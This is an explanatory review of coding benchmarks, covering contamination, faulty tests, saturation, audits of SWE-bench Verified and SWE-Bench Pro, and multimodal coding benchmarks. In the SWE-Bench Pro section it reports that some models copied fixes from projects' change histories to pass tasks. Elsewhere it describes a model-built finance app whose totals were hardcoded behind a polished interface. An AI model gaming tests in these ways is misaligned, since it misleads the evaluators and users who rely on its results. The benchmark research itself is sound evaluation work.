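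Errors remain because a model can overlook a rule when it writes the validator. People make such mistakes too, and Wang and colleagues mention that a problem at the 2007 ICPC World Finals had an invalid test.

### Problems the model has already seen

Better tests do not help if the model has memorised the solution. *MHPP* (Dai, Lu and colleagues, 2024) ran a leakage detector on MBPP's test problems, which flagged 65.4% of them as contaminated. MBPP's crowd workers could consult websites while writing their problems, and nobody filtered out the copies. *MHPP* found many of the problems on GeeksforGeeks, a site of programming tutorials. A large model trained on web text has probably seen such problems, though it might have solved many of them anyway. MBPP also has faults that lower scores. Unclear descriptions, missing constraints and wrong tests accounted for 18.8% of the errors that strong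 models such as GPT-4 made on it.

Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval by hand, which kept it out of training data only until they published it. In *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for its prompts and found every one at least 43 times, with a median of 99. Developers try to filter such copies out of their training data, usually by matching text, but this works poorly for code because renaming a variable changes a program's text without changing what the program does.

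Problems can also leak without anyone copying them from the web. People who test a commercial model send it the benchmark's prompts, and its developer may later train on a sample of user requests. Developers also train on problems and solutions that other models have written. Matton and colleagues found many prompts equivalent to HumanEval's in evol-instruct, a popular collection of this kind. A developer who picks the version of a model with the best HumanEval score also fits the model to the benchmark, even if no HumanEval problem was in the training data.

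Matton and colleagues built LBPP (Less Basic Python Problems) to test models on problems absent from their training data. Annotators with experience of competitive programming wrote 161 new problems in HumanEval's format. Reviewers checked that each was original and hard to find online, and rejected about a third of the proposals as unoriginal, too easy or ambiguous. Leading models scored up to 43 percentage points lower on LBPP than on HumanEval, and up to 27 points lower than on MBPP. Mistral Large scored 92% on HumanEval, the highest of the 28 models, and 50% on LBPP, the fifth highest. GPT-4 scored 80% on MBPP and 53% on LBPP.

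These drops do not measure leakage alone. The annotators had to write problems that a strong model failed to solve, so any model would score lower on LBPP. Models that did well on HumanEval also tended to do well on LBPP. Some moved several ranks, which could be a sign of leakage, but it could also be chance, because a score near 50% on only 161 problems has a standard error of about four points.

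In a smaller experiment in the same work, Matton and colleagues gave one of their own models extra training on evol-instruct. Its HumanEval score rose by 9% and its MBPP score by 2%, but its LBPP score did not change. The extra training improved the model on problems similar to those in the data, but not on harder problems of the same format.

LiveCodeBench's release dates guard against the most direct kind of leakage, but only until the next model trains on newer data, so somebody has to keep adding problems. The method also depends on developers reporting the correct cutoff date for all their training data, including any added late.

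A problem published last week can still closely resemble one that the model has practised. Matton and colleagues argue that there are only so many short, self-contained, interview-style problems, and that large collections of model-written problems may already include most of them. Using recent problems also doesn't stop a developer from choosing between versions of a model by their LiveCodeBench scores. Still, models in the 2026 contests solved problems that nobody had yet published, so memorised solutions cannot explain all of the progress.

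Another option is to keep the tests and solutions private, as Dai and colleagues do with the 210 problems they wrote. Researchers send in their models' programs and receive a report. GPT-4o had a pass@1 of 51.1% on these problems, against 91.0% on HumanEval. Matton and colleagues published LBPP in full, knowing that it would eventually leak into training data, because outsiders cannot inspect the failures on a hidden benchmark or check its quality.

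### When the best models score alike

A benchmark with sound tests and no leakage still stops being useful for comparison when every leading model does equally well. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for this in 60 text benchmarks, covering coding along with mathematics, general knowledge and other subjects. They compared the best score on each benchmark, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, and divided the gap by its statistical uncertainty:

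R = (s₁ − s₅) / √( s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m )

Here m is the square root of the number of test items. The saturation index is S = exp(−R²), which is 1 when the five best models tie and approaches 0 as their scores spread out. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S is at least 0.7.

If a benchmark has 400 problems, and the best model scores 92% and the fifth best 90%, then m is 20, R is about 0.22 and S is 0.95, so the benchmark is heavily saturated. If the fifth best model scored 80%, S would be 0.29, and the benchmark would still distinguish the leading models.

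By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, but that count depends a good deal on the choice of m. Using the square root of the number of problems treats 400 problems as 20, which overstates the uncertainty. With m = 400, the first example has an S of only 0.38. Akhtar and colleagues tested this alternative and found that the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order, but only 18.3% kept the same saturation band out of five. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the count of saturated benchmarks.

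Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks released in the past 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but this difference was not statistically significant by itself. Larger test sets were less saturated, partly because of how S is calculated. More problems reduce the uncertainty, which lowers S for the same gap in scores. Benchmarks assembled by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

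Benchmarks with open-ended questions did not take longer to saturate than multiple-choice ones, and multilingual benchmarks appeared to last longer mostly because they were newer. Akhtar and colleagues also conclude that hiding the test data does not prevent saturation, but only four of their 60 benchmarks hid it, too few to settle the question. They recommend larger or harder test sets that are refreshed regularly, margins of error reported with the scores, and a rule set in advance for when to retire a benchmark.

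If a benchmark is valid and the best models all score near the top, they may have mastered the task. Before concluding that they have, someone has to look at the problems they still fail.

### The problems that every model fails

In *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (November 2025), Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, one attempt at each of 865 tasks from four benchmarks. All six models failed the same 114 tasks. One came from HumanEval, two from MBPP and 35 from a set of 175 LiveCodeBench problems published between January and April 2025. The other 76 came from the 148 hardest tasks in BigCodeBench, which tests whether a model can use software libraries.

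Sharifloo and colleagues measured the length, branching and nesting of the reference solutions and found a clear link with failure only on LiveCodeBench, so long or intricate solutions don't fully explain the failures. They then read the failed programs and sorted the causes, often finding more than one for a single task.

Some of these causes are real weaknesses. In 67 tasks, a model had roughly the right approach but left out part of the algorithm or got it wrong. In 45, it mistook the problem for a different one. The HumanEval failure is of the second kind. The function receives a string of square brackets and must report whether one pair is nested inside another. All six models treated this as the familiar exercise of checking whether brackets balance. Their programs kept a list of open brackets and returned "true" as soon as one closed while another was still open. They therefore return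 "true" on "[[]", but the correct answer is "false" because the first bracket never closes and so there is no outer pair. The models also missed unusual cases in 29 tasks, such as files in a subfolder of the folder they were told to convert.

The 42 formatting failures are harder to classify. In one LiveCodeBench problem, the expected answer was "23", with the quotation marks, but the models printed 23. Leaving out the quotation marks is a mistake if the problem statement clearly requires them, but it shows little about whether a model can solve the problem.

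Many BigCodeBench tasks were themselves faulty, because the description left something open, such as the column names in an output file, and the tests accepted only one choice. Llama-3.3-70B did best of the six on these tasks, though it was among the weakest on the other three benchmarks. One task involved going through the addresses in a network. Claude Sonnet 4 skipped two that programmers conventionally reserve, while Llama included every address, as the prompt literally said, and passed. Sharifloo and colleagues do not count how many of the 114 tasks were faulty, so readers cannot subtract them from the total. The six models are also well behind today's best, which score around 90% on LiveCodeBench and have probably solved many of those 35 problems, but better models will not remove the ambiguity in the BigCodeBench tasks.

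### The same faults in larger projects

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, takes its tasks from real software rather than small puzzles. Each task begins with an issue (a bug report or feature request on GitHub) from one of 12 Python projects. The model receives the issue and the project's code, and has to change the code to resolve it. The hidden tests include those that came with the developers' own fix and others that check that nothing else has broken. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified.

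OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company re-examined the benchmark in February 2026. It chose the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. The tests or the description had serious faults in 82 of these tasks (59.4%), which make up about 16% of the benchmark. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so much of the apparent room for improvement consisted of tasks that a correct solution could fail.

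In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the issue did not mention. For example, one test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that gives the function any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the issue did not request. In one task, the model has to fix a single bug in a mathematical function, but the developers' change fixed three problems with that function, and the tests cover all three.

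OpenAI also checked for contamination. It had GPT-5, which could see the answers, question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns to draw out details they should not know. Each of the three could recite some of the official fixes or task descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash gave the exact replacement code and its line numbers when given only a task's identifier.

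Leaked answers help a model more when the tests are overly strict. A model that has to guess the name `get_annotation` will usually fail, while one that remembers the project's code may get it right. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the issue did not name, which it recalled from a later version of the software. The audit covered only tasks that o3 had trouble with, so it could find tests that reject correct programs but was unlikely to find tests that accept incorrect ones. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

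OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. An automatic filter had flagged 286 suspect tasks. AI agents that could run the code investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers per task, working separately, put the number at 249, or 34.1%. Besides strict tests and vague descriptions, the reviewers found misleading descriptions and tests so thin that an incomplete fix would pass.

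If all 200 tasks were impossible, no model could score above 72.6%, so models must have passed some of them. Thin tests explain part of this, and cheating may explain another part. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings. The firm had found some models copying the solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

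OpenAI attributes the problem to where the tasks come from. Developers write issues and tests for colleagues who can ask questions, and their tests check one particular change, not every acceptable way of making it. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks for testing models. That should remove the mismatch between issues and tests, but it would not prevent ordinary mistakes like those in HumanEval's reference solutions.

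## What kinds of programming the problem sets leave out

A model could solve every problem in HumanEval and LiveCodeBench honestly, with no leaked answers and no faulty tests, and never have drawn a line. The case for separate datasets of visual-output tasks, such as TurtleBench, starts from this gap. Written out in full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The standard problem sets contain almost no visual-output tasks.
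2. A model's score on those sets does not predict how well it does on visual-output tasks.
3. The sets' method of scoring, which compares output values, does not work on pictures.
4. People use models for visual-output tasks often enough for the results to matter.

Conclusion: finding out how well models do such tasks requires new datasets.

The conclusion depends on all four claims. If the standard sets already had plenty of drawing tasks, there would be no gap. If a contest score predicted drawing skill, the gap would be harmless, because the contest score could stand in for a drawing score. If hidden tests could check pictures, benchmark makers could add drawing tasks to their existing sets. And if hardly anyone asked models for charts, images or web pages, few people would care about the result.

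Researchers who study ordinary software make parts of the same argument. Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) write in *Trace2Eval* that contest problems and bug repairs "cover only part of the work users delegate to coding agents". Bytedance Seed, the AI team of TikTok's parent company, writes in its *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) that current agents "solve competition-level problems yet often fail to reliably complete practical tasks", and gives the example of building a well-designed application in one pass.

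Hidden tests could not check the flower of twelve dodecagons, which gives some support to the premise about scoring. Testing whether contest scores predict drawing skill would require scores on drawing tasks. The remaining two premises can mostly be checked by counting how many visual-output tasks the standard sets contain and how often people ask for them.

### A list of concepts with no entry for pictures

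Five annotators working for Yadav and colleagues gave a single main concept to each HumanEval problem and to each of 164 randomly chosen MBPP problems. They also rated every problem as easy, medium or hard. The annotators were postgraduate computer science students with at least three years' experience of Python and competitive programming, and they worked without internet access or a time limit.

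| | HumanEval | MBPP sample |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in the five commonest concepts | 72.1% | 77.3% |
| Problems needing an intermediate concept, such as recursion | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| Problems needing an advanced concept, such as dynamic programming | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| Problems rated easy | 84.8% | 89.6% |
| Problems rated hard | 0.6% | 0% |

The five most common concepts were mathematics, control flow, basic data structures, variables and data types, and Python's built-in functions. Fourteen of the 38 concepts did not appear, including object-oriented programming, linked lists and backtracking. The difficulty ratings are rough, since all five annotators agreed on only 39% of the HumanEval problems. But four of the five agreed on another 29%, and the lean towards easy problems is too strong for disagreement among annotators to explain.

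Yadav and colleagues built a more balanced set by rewriting problems from LeetCode and GeeksforGeeks by hand, so that a model could not simply match them to problems it remembered. One problem turns the longest-substring puzzle into a row of cars at a car show, and the program must find the longest stretch in which no brand appears twice. GPT-4 had a pass@1 of 12.4% on the new set, far below its score on HumanEval.

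This new set has no drawing tasks either, because its list of concepts leaves them out. Yadav and colleagues compiled the list from LeetCode, GeeksforGeeks and HackerEarth, where people practise for interviews and contests. It has entries for tries (trees that store words letter by letter), bit manipulation and maximum flow, but none for graphics, plotting, layout or animation. The nearest entry is "Pattern Replication", which probably means the beginner's exercise of printing a triangle of asterisks. An ordinary test can check that output because it is text, as it is in the Art problems on code.golf.

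A benchmark could therefore cover all 38 concepts and never require a picture. The labels also wouldn't show that a problem was a drawing task. An annotator who had to choose a single concept for the flower of dodecagons would probably choose control flow, because the program is one loop inside another, and the flower would count as another problem about loops. The study is good evidence that HumanEval and MBPP are narrow, but because its list of concepts comes from LeetCode, it can only show which parts of LeetCode they leave out.

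Programming problem sets favour tasks that a test can grade by comparing values. LiveCodeBench, for example, filters out problems with several correct answers, so it would exclude a request to draw a unicorn, which many different drawings could satisfy. Among LeetCode-style sets, the text art in CodeGolf Bench comes closest to an exception.

### Geometry without drawing

One objection is that programming contests include a lot of geometry. Contestants have to find the shortest fence around a set of points, or the area where two circles overlap, and both are hard without some grasp of shapes in space.

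The flower shows how drawing tasks differ from contest tasks. A contest version might require the distance between two opposite corners of a regular dodecagon with sides of 50 units. The answer is 50 / sin 15°, or about 193.185, and the judge accepts any number close enough. A program can print this in one line without drawing anything.

The drawing program contains no trigonometry. The hard part is knowing that the turtle must turn by the outside angle of each corner (30 degrees), not the inside angle (150 degrees). If it turns 150 degrees each time, it still returns to its starting point after twelve moves, but it draws a twelve-pointed star instead of a twelve-sided polygon. A model that has solved hundreds of contest problems about polygons may never have had to avoid that mistake.

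Some contest problems come closer to drawing. They require a construction, such as the corners of a polygon with a given area or a grid filled with letters according to a rule, and a checker confirms that the result meets the conditions. Anyone could plot the answer and look at it, but the conditions are exact and don't cover whether a label is legible, whether one shape hides another, or whether a drawn animal looks like a unicorn.

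Geometry problems do not make up for the lack of drawing tasks in the standard problem sets. They do make it more plausible that contest scores predict drawing skill, because both kinds of task use angles and coordinates, so being good at one helps a model with the other.

### Interface work in benchmarks built from real projects

Benchmarks built from software projects might include the missing drawing tasks, since real software has menus, charts and web pages. Two groups of researchers have counted how many of these tasks such benchmarks contain.

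*SWE-Compass* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) takes its categories from programmers' discussions on GitHub and on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site. A language model labelled the discussions, and the researchers grouped and revised the labels over five rounds. They arrived at eight kinds of task, such as bug fixing and refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does), and eight areas of programming, including user interface design. Because these categories come from programmers' conversations rather than a practice site, a gap in a benchmark can show up as a nearly empty category.

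Xu and colleagues then labelled 2,480 tasks, all bug fixes, from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and three similar benchmarks. Application development accounted for 32.6% of the tasks and user interfaces for 3.0%, or about 74 tasks. The choice of language partly explains the small share of user interface tasks, since 71.7% of all the tasks were in Python and only 8.7% in JavaScript, the main language of web pages. Xu and colleagues put graphics in the same category as games, multimedia and networking, so their categories don't distinguish drawing tasks from networking tasks.

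In *SWE-Journey*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model label the tasks in four existing benchmarks and in their own, which has 30 long tasks with a simulated user. A task could have more than one label. The table gives the share of tasks in each benchmark that the model labelled as interface work.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Interface work | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 0.0% | Deng and colleagues |
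| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 6.4% | Deng and colleagues |
| SWE-EVO (upgrades between software versions) | 48 | 0.0% | Deng and colleagues |
| SWE-Marathon (very long projects) | About 20 | 20.0% | Deng and colleagues |
| SWE-Journey | 30 | 3.3% | Deng and colleagues |
| Five benchmarks combined | 2,480 | 3.0% | Xu and colleagues |

The table's size for SWE-Marathon, about 20 tasks, is inferred from its percentages, which are all multiples of five. If that is right, its 20% is four tasks. SWE-Journey's 3.3% is one task. A separate label for graphics, 3D, rendering and animation applies to eight tasks (1.6%) in SWE-bench Verified and none in SWE-Journey.

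SWE-Journey's list of labels has the same weakness as the list of concepts from LeetCode. Deng and colleagues derived it from the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, so a kind of work absent from both would have no label. To make their own set varied, they chose 30 starting tasks that covered as many labels as possible, and they cut the weight of bug fixing from 61.7% to 19.7% when they sampled new directions for those tasks. The finished set still has only one interface task.

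A benchmark can also include interface tasks without scoring how the interface looks. In SWE-Compass, Claude Sonnet 4 did better on user interfaces than in any other area, solving 44.7% of those tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code, against an average of 32.9%. GPT-4.1, in a different agent program, did worse on interfaces (17.8%) than on average (21.4%). Xu and colleagues attribute the generally high interface scores to mature tools and to tests that run quickly and give clear results.

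Those tests can confirm that a click opens a menu, but they would not normally detect that the menu covers the text beneath it. Xu and colleagues also took tasks only from projects whose tests they could run, so changes that affected only appearance were probably among the most likely to be left out. The first premise therefore holds almost without exception for LeetCode-style sets. Benchmarks built from real projects contain some interface code, though not much, and they score its behaviour.

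### What people ask coding assistants to do

Shi and colleagues provide the most recent evidence on how people use coding agents. They randomly sampled 20,000 sessions from an online coding agent's traffic in June and July 2026, about the same number each day, from users who had agreed to the research. Of these, 14,603 involved code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled each one by task type, technical field, the setting in which the result would be used, and the user's role. The researchers labelled 1,531 tasks from three versions of SWE-bench in the same way.

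Debugging made up 62.2% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 14.2% of the coding sessions. The setting was programming itself in 98.6% of the SWE-bench tasks but in only 41.8% of the sessions, and the rest had settings such as finance, education and games. Software developers accounted for 81.5% of the SWE-bench tasks and 68.0% of the sessions. The other roles include analysts, product managers and designers, some of whom presumably judge a program by what appears on the screen because they do not read the code.

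Shi and colleagues also found that SWE-bench contains too little web development compared with real use. They measure the overall mismatch as a total variation distance:

TV = ½ Σ |p − q|

Here p is a category's share of the benchmark, q is its share of the coding sessions, and the sum runs over all categories. TV is 0 if the benchmark and the sessions have identical shares and 1 if they have no categories in common. For detailed technical fields, the TV between SWE-bench and the sessions is 0.53, so 53% of the benchmark's tasks would have to change field to match the sessions.

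SWE-bench's shortfall in web development must be less than 53 percentage points, and may be much less. The shares in each collection add up to 100%, so SWE-bench's excesses must equal its shortfalls, and each comes to 53 points. Debugging alone accounts for 48 points of the excess. Web development shares the shortfall with every other neglected field. A LeetCode-style set has no problems that involve building a web page, so it misses all of the web development that people do.

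Bytedance Seed reports a much stronger preference for visible results among developers who use coding agents. Their requests for front-end work (the part of a website or application that people see and use) far outnumbered requests about servers, other applications or whole systems. Most of the code the agents worked with was in JavaScript, TypeScript, CSS and HTML, the languages of web pages.

There are two reasons to discount this. First, the data comes from one company's users and reflects the habits of developers in mainland China, where, for example, the web framework Vue was more than three times as common as its rival React. Second, the team counted requests, not projects. As the team points out, a developer who adjusts a page can see the result at once and ask for another change. If a page takes ten requests and a server feature takes two, and developers build equal numbers of each,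 front-end work will account for 83% of the requests.

Counts of this kind also vary greatly by source. Bytedance Seed found that bug fixing was the most common type of task, while it made up 13.8% of the sessions that Shi and colleagues could label by task type. Both sources found that people ask for a good deal of front-end work, but their data can't establish how much of the world's coding it represents.

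### Programmers' votes against benchmark scores

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether benchmark rankings match what programmers prefer, using an earlier generation of models. The researchers released a free extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular program for writing code. As a programmer typed, the extension showed suggested continuations from two models in random order. Accepting one counted as a vote for its model. Over three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes on ten models.

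Algorithm design, which is the business of contest problems, made up only 18% of the tasks. The rest included front-end components, server code and machine-learning pipelines. Chi and colleagues ranked the ten models by votes and compared the order with the order on three benchmarks: LiveCodeBench, BigCodeBench and LiveBench, another regularly updated test. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is

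ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A value of 1 means that the two orders are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The three correlations were 0.10, −0.10 and −0.15. The correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers in a chat window, was 0.62 for coding questions.

Ten models are very few, so these results may be less damning for the benchmarks than they look. If two rankings of ten models differ only in that the best and worst have swapped places, Σd² is 162 and ρ falls from 1 to 0.02. A few unusual models can therefore lower the correlation sharply. Chi and colleagues found that smaller models, such as GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 Coder, ranked higher on the benchmarks than in the votes. They suspect that these models had seen too many contest-style problems in training. The ten models were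 also all strong for their time, and the order of similarly strong models changes easily.

Chi and colleagues also compared how often each model beat each of the others on front-end and back-end tasks with how often it did so on algorithm design. Of the 90 win rates, 28 differed substantially, by more than about 17 percentage points. Only 6 differed substantially between Python and other languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better against four of its nine rivals on front-end and back-end tasks than on algorithm design, while Llama 3.1 405B did worse against four. For these models, skill at algorithms was therefore a poor guide to skill at everyday software.

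This comparison does not show that algorithmic skill is a poor guide to drawing, because it combines front-end code with back-end code, which has no visual output. The extension also offered only short completions, and programmers took a median of seven seconds to choose between them. They usually chose before they could have run the code, so they could vote for a suggestion that would have ruined the page.

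### How much the appearance matters

Not all demand for front-end work is demand for pictures. Much front-end code handles logic that ordinary tests can verify, such as checking that a form is complete. Deng and colleagues found that 15.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro involve a front-end framework, more than twice the share they labelled as interface work.

Shi and colleagues examined the reasons human reviewers gave for preferring one model's output to another's. Reviewers mentioned whether the program had the requested functions in 58.5% of reviews, and whether it ran in 33.8%. They mentioned the layout and ease of use of the interface in 13.8%, and the organisation of displayed information in 6.2%. These figures cover all kinds of coding task, including many with nothing to display, so appearance probably matters more when a program has a visual display.

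Software experts then set the scoring weights, giving 7.5% to the interface and 5% to the presentation of information, so what the user sees counts for an eighth of the score. Shi and colleagues applied these weights to 129 tasks reconstructed from the real sessions, with a language model as the judge. They tested 19 pairings of a model with an agent program, and every one scored lower on user experience than on accuracy or code quality. Claude Fable 5, the strongest on its first attempts, scored 92.3% for accuracy, 96.1% for code quality and 81.8% for user experience in Claude Code. The user-experience score also rewards useful extra features, so the gap is not purely visual.

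Two cases show that a model can get an application's function or its appearance right without the other. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the server code for a workflow management application, but the front end was a placeholder with no pages or usable controls. Tests of the individual server functions might well have passed, though nobody could have used the application. GLM-5.3 wrote a finance application whose polished pages would have impressed someone grading a screenshot, but the totals were fixed numbers written into the code, and submitting an expense changed nothing.

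People use models for work that they then look at, so the fourth premise holds for web pages and interfaces. These studies support it much less strongly for other visual tasks. The labelling scheme that Shi and colleagues used has separate fields for data visualisation, game development and multimedia, so researchers could use it to measure demand for charts and animations. It has no field for turtle graphics, and few people are likely to ask a coding agent for drawings such as a flower made of dodecagons. A benchmark of turtle drawings therefore needs a different justification, which is that drawing reveals something about a model's abilities that its scores on other tasks do not.

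## Programming problems stated partly in pictures

The simplest way to bring pictures into a LeetCode-style benchmark is to put them in the question. The model gets a diagram alongside the text, or in place of most of it, and writes a program that returns a value, so hidden tests can still check the program. MMCode does this with contest figures, HumanEval-V with redrawn puzzles, and Code-Vision with flowcharts.

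### The illustrated problems that LiveCodeBench dropped

In *MMCode*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) collected problems from ten contest sites, including Codeforces, AtCoder and LeetCode, and found images in 18.8% of them. Jain and colleagues excluded all problems with images from LiveCodeBench, for quality and consistency, even those that could be solved without the images. For CodeContests+, Wang and colleagues removed illustrated problems only if they couldn't be properly understood without the image. They also removed seven other kinds of problem, which together with these reduced the set from 13,610 problems to 11,690.

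LiveCodeBench left out problems with images, which made sense in early 2024, when most models specialised in code accepted only text. The benchmark could probably have kept many of them as plain text, though, because models solved MMCode's illustrated problems about as often with the images deleted.

### MMCode and the image-removal control

MMCode has 3,548 problems with 6,620 images. More than half of the problems come from Codeforces, and only 77 come from LeetCode. The researchers checked every image by hand, because using a model might have biased the selection, and removed those that were only decorative, such as anime screenshots. Graphs (networks of points and lines) are the most common type of image, at 20.9%, followed by mathematical figures and plane geometry. Many of the images illustrate a sample input and its output.

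In one problem, sticks lie on a square table. Arthur sits at the bottom edge and pulls the sticks towards him one at a time, without turning them or touching the others. The program must print an order in which he can remove them all. A figure shows how a stick slides off the table, but a solver could manage without it because the text states every rule and the input gives the coordinates of each stick's ends.

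The same problem may be scored wrongly. Its statement accepts any valid order, and the expected output for the first sample is 2 4 1 3. The order 2 1 4 3 is also correct, because sticks 1 and 4 lie above different parts of the bottom edge and cannot block each other. Li and colleagues describe a judge that compares outputs with stored answers. Unless it has a special checker for this problem, it would reject a correct program that printed a different valid order. CodeContests' original tests could also reject correct programs.

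Evaluating models on the whole set would have been expensive, so the researchers sampled 263 problems. GPT-4V, the strongest model, solved 19.4% of them. That score alone doesn't show whether GPT-4V had trouble with the pictures, because contest problems are hard even without pictures. A high score wouldn't show that a model had used the pictures either.

The usual control is to delete the image and run the model again. If the score falls, the model was using the image, but an unchanged score could mean either that the text was sufficient or that the model couldn't read the image. GPT-4V solved 18.3% of the 263 problems without images, about three fewer than with them. Gemini Pro Vision, which received the images, scored 5.0%, while the text-only Gemini Pro scored 5.7%. Li and colleagues say GPT-4V's gain confirms that the images contain critical information, but a difference of three problems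 is too small to show this.

*Code-Vision* (2025) repeats the control on MMCode and also finds little difference, which it attributes to the text being sufficient for most problems.

### HumanEval-V: puzzles that need the diagram

For *HumanEval-V*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) wanted problems that nobody could solve without the picture. They looked through MMCode and Python questions with images on Stack Overflow. Fewer than 5% of the contest problems they viewed met their standards. In one rejected problem, the program has to stack books as compactly as possible. The image shows one possible stack, but only the text gives the stacking rules and the sizes of the books.

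The researchers turned the ideas behind the surviving problems into 100 new tasks, with redrawn diagrams and as little text as possible. Four annotators then refined variations suggested by GPT-4o into up to two more versions of each task, for a total of 253. Each annotator spent more than 200 hours on the work. Every task has at least five tests, and most have ten. The reference solutions are about as complex as those in HumanEval, so a model that interprets the diagram correctly should have little trouble with the code.

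One task adapts a Codeforces problem about shrinking a grid. The original input specifies how many times smaller the result should be, but the new version leaves this number out. The diagram shows examples in which each two-by-two block of numbers becomes one number, for instance the smallest in the block. Under that rule, a grid with the rows 5 1 8 2, 3 7 4 6, 9 2 1 1 and 6 4 3 5 would shrink to one with the rows 1 2 and 2 1. The model has to work out both the block size and the rule from the picture. A variant uses blocks of three.

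Of the 22 models in the main comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest pass@1, at 36.8%. The best model with freely downloadable weights, Pixtral 124B, reached 21.3%. OpenAI's o1, tested separately, reached 40.6%. When the five commercial models in the main comparison received only the function's opening lines, without the diagram, none solved any of the tasks.

| Set | Model | pass@1 with the picture | pass@1 without it |
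|---|---|---|---|
| MMCode | GPT-4V | 19.4% | 18.3% |
| MMCode | Gemini Pro (the Vision version for pictures) | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| HumanEval-V | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.8% | 0% |
| HumanEval-V | GPT-4o | 27.7% | 0% |
| HumanEval-V | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 22.9% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues also replaced each diagram with a description written by a person. GPT-4o's pass@3 was then 96.5%, compared with 40.5% when it wrote the program from its own description of the diagram. This shows that the code is easy, and the control without the diagram shows that the picture is necessary. Together, the two controls are strong evidence that the models' main weakness on this set was reading diagrams. MMCode has no comparable test, because a model wrote the captions that replaced its images.

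The models could often read a diagram correctly on some attempts but not on others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass@100 was 74.3%, about twice its pass@1. Letting it see its failed tests and retry up to four times raised its pass@1 to 55.3%. Zhang and colleagues attribute about 90% of such corrections to a better understanding of the diagram and task. But a failed test includes an input and its correct output, which give a clue to the rule, so part of the gain may come from these examples rather than from reading the diagram better.

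The researchers also had GPT-4o grade the models' descriptions of the diagrams from 1 to 3 on three criteria. GPT-4o's own descriptions averaged 2.9, 2.0 and 1.3 on the tasks it went on to solve, and 2.8, 1.6 and 1.2 on all tasks. The grades did little to separate correct readings of the diagrams from wrong ones, whereas running the program on ten inputs usually does so at once. Being able to check programs this way is a large advantage of having them return values.

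### Code-Vision: programs from flowcharts

Code-Vision has 438 tasks, made by turning problems from HumanEval and LeetCode into flowcharts. The survey by Zhao and colleagues lists 338. The model is given a flowchart and must write the program, which ordinary tests then check. Code-Vision tested twelve models.

A flowchart gives the model more information than a problem statement does, because it lays out the method. For the longest-substring puzzle, a flowchart would have one box for moving the right edge of the window, a decision box for whether the new character is already in the window, and an arrow to a box that moves the left edge. The model would only have to follow the boxes and arrows in the right order, without coming up with the sliding window itself. Code-Vision therefore tests translating a method into code more than solving a problem.

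Deleting the flowcharts lowered scores by much more than deleting the images did on MMCode, so the models relied on the flowcharts. But this control can't rule out that they were recalling solutions from memory. HumanEval's problems appear many times on GitHub, and a model that recognises one from a few words in a flowchart could write a solution it has seen before. Deleting the flowchart also deletes those words, so the score would fall in the same way whether the model worked from memory or followed the arrows.

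Zhao and colleagues also gave models the flowcharts in Mermaid, a text notation for diagrams. They report that using Mermaid reduced the number of programs that failed to compile, which suggests that some failures came from misreading the image.

M²EVAL, introduced in *Multilingual Multimodal Software Developer for Code Generation* (2025), has 300 problems and extends the format to ten programming languages. The paper argues that most earlier work on images and code dealt only with "code-based drawing", where the program recreates the image it is given, and neglected other kinds of programs. This is the reverse of the complaint about LeetCode-style sets, which is that they leave out drawing tasks.

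### Changing the picture instead of removing it

Zhao and colleagues write in their 2026 survey that benchmarks of this kind "still require ablations or counterfactual images" to show that a program depends on the picture. Researchers have already run ablations, which remove part of the input, on MMCode, HumanEval-V and Code-Vision. The criticism therefore holds only for counterfactual images, a test in which researchers change the picture but not the text and check whether the program changes to match.

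HumanEval-V could be used for such a test because some variants share a function signature and differ only in the diagram. Zhang and colleagues compared models' pass rates within each group of related tasks, leaving out groups where every task had a pass rate of zero. The median standard deviation was about 0.4. In a group of two, that means the pass rates differ by 0.8, such as 0.9 on one task and 0.1 on the other. The researchers used this to show that the variants are not just repeats. It also suggests that models often understood one version of a diagram and failed on a similar one, but nobody has reported whether the failed programs followed the old rule or another wrong rule.

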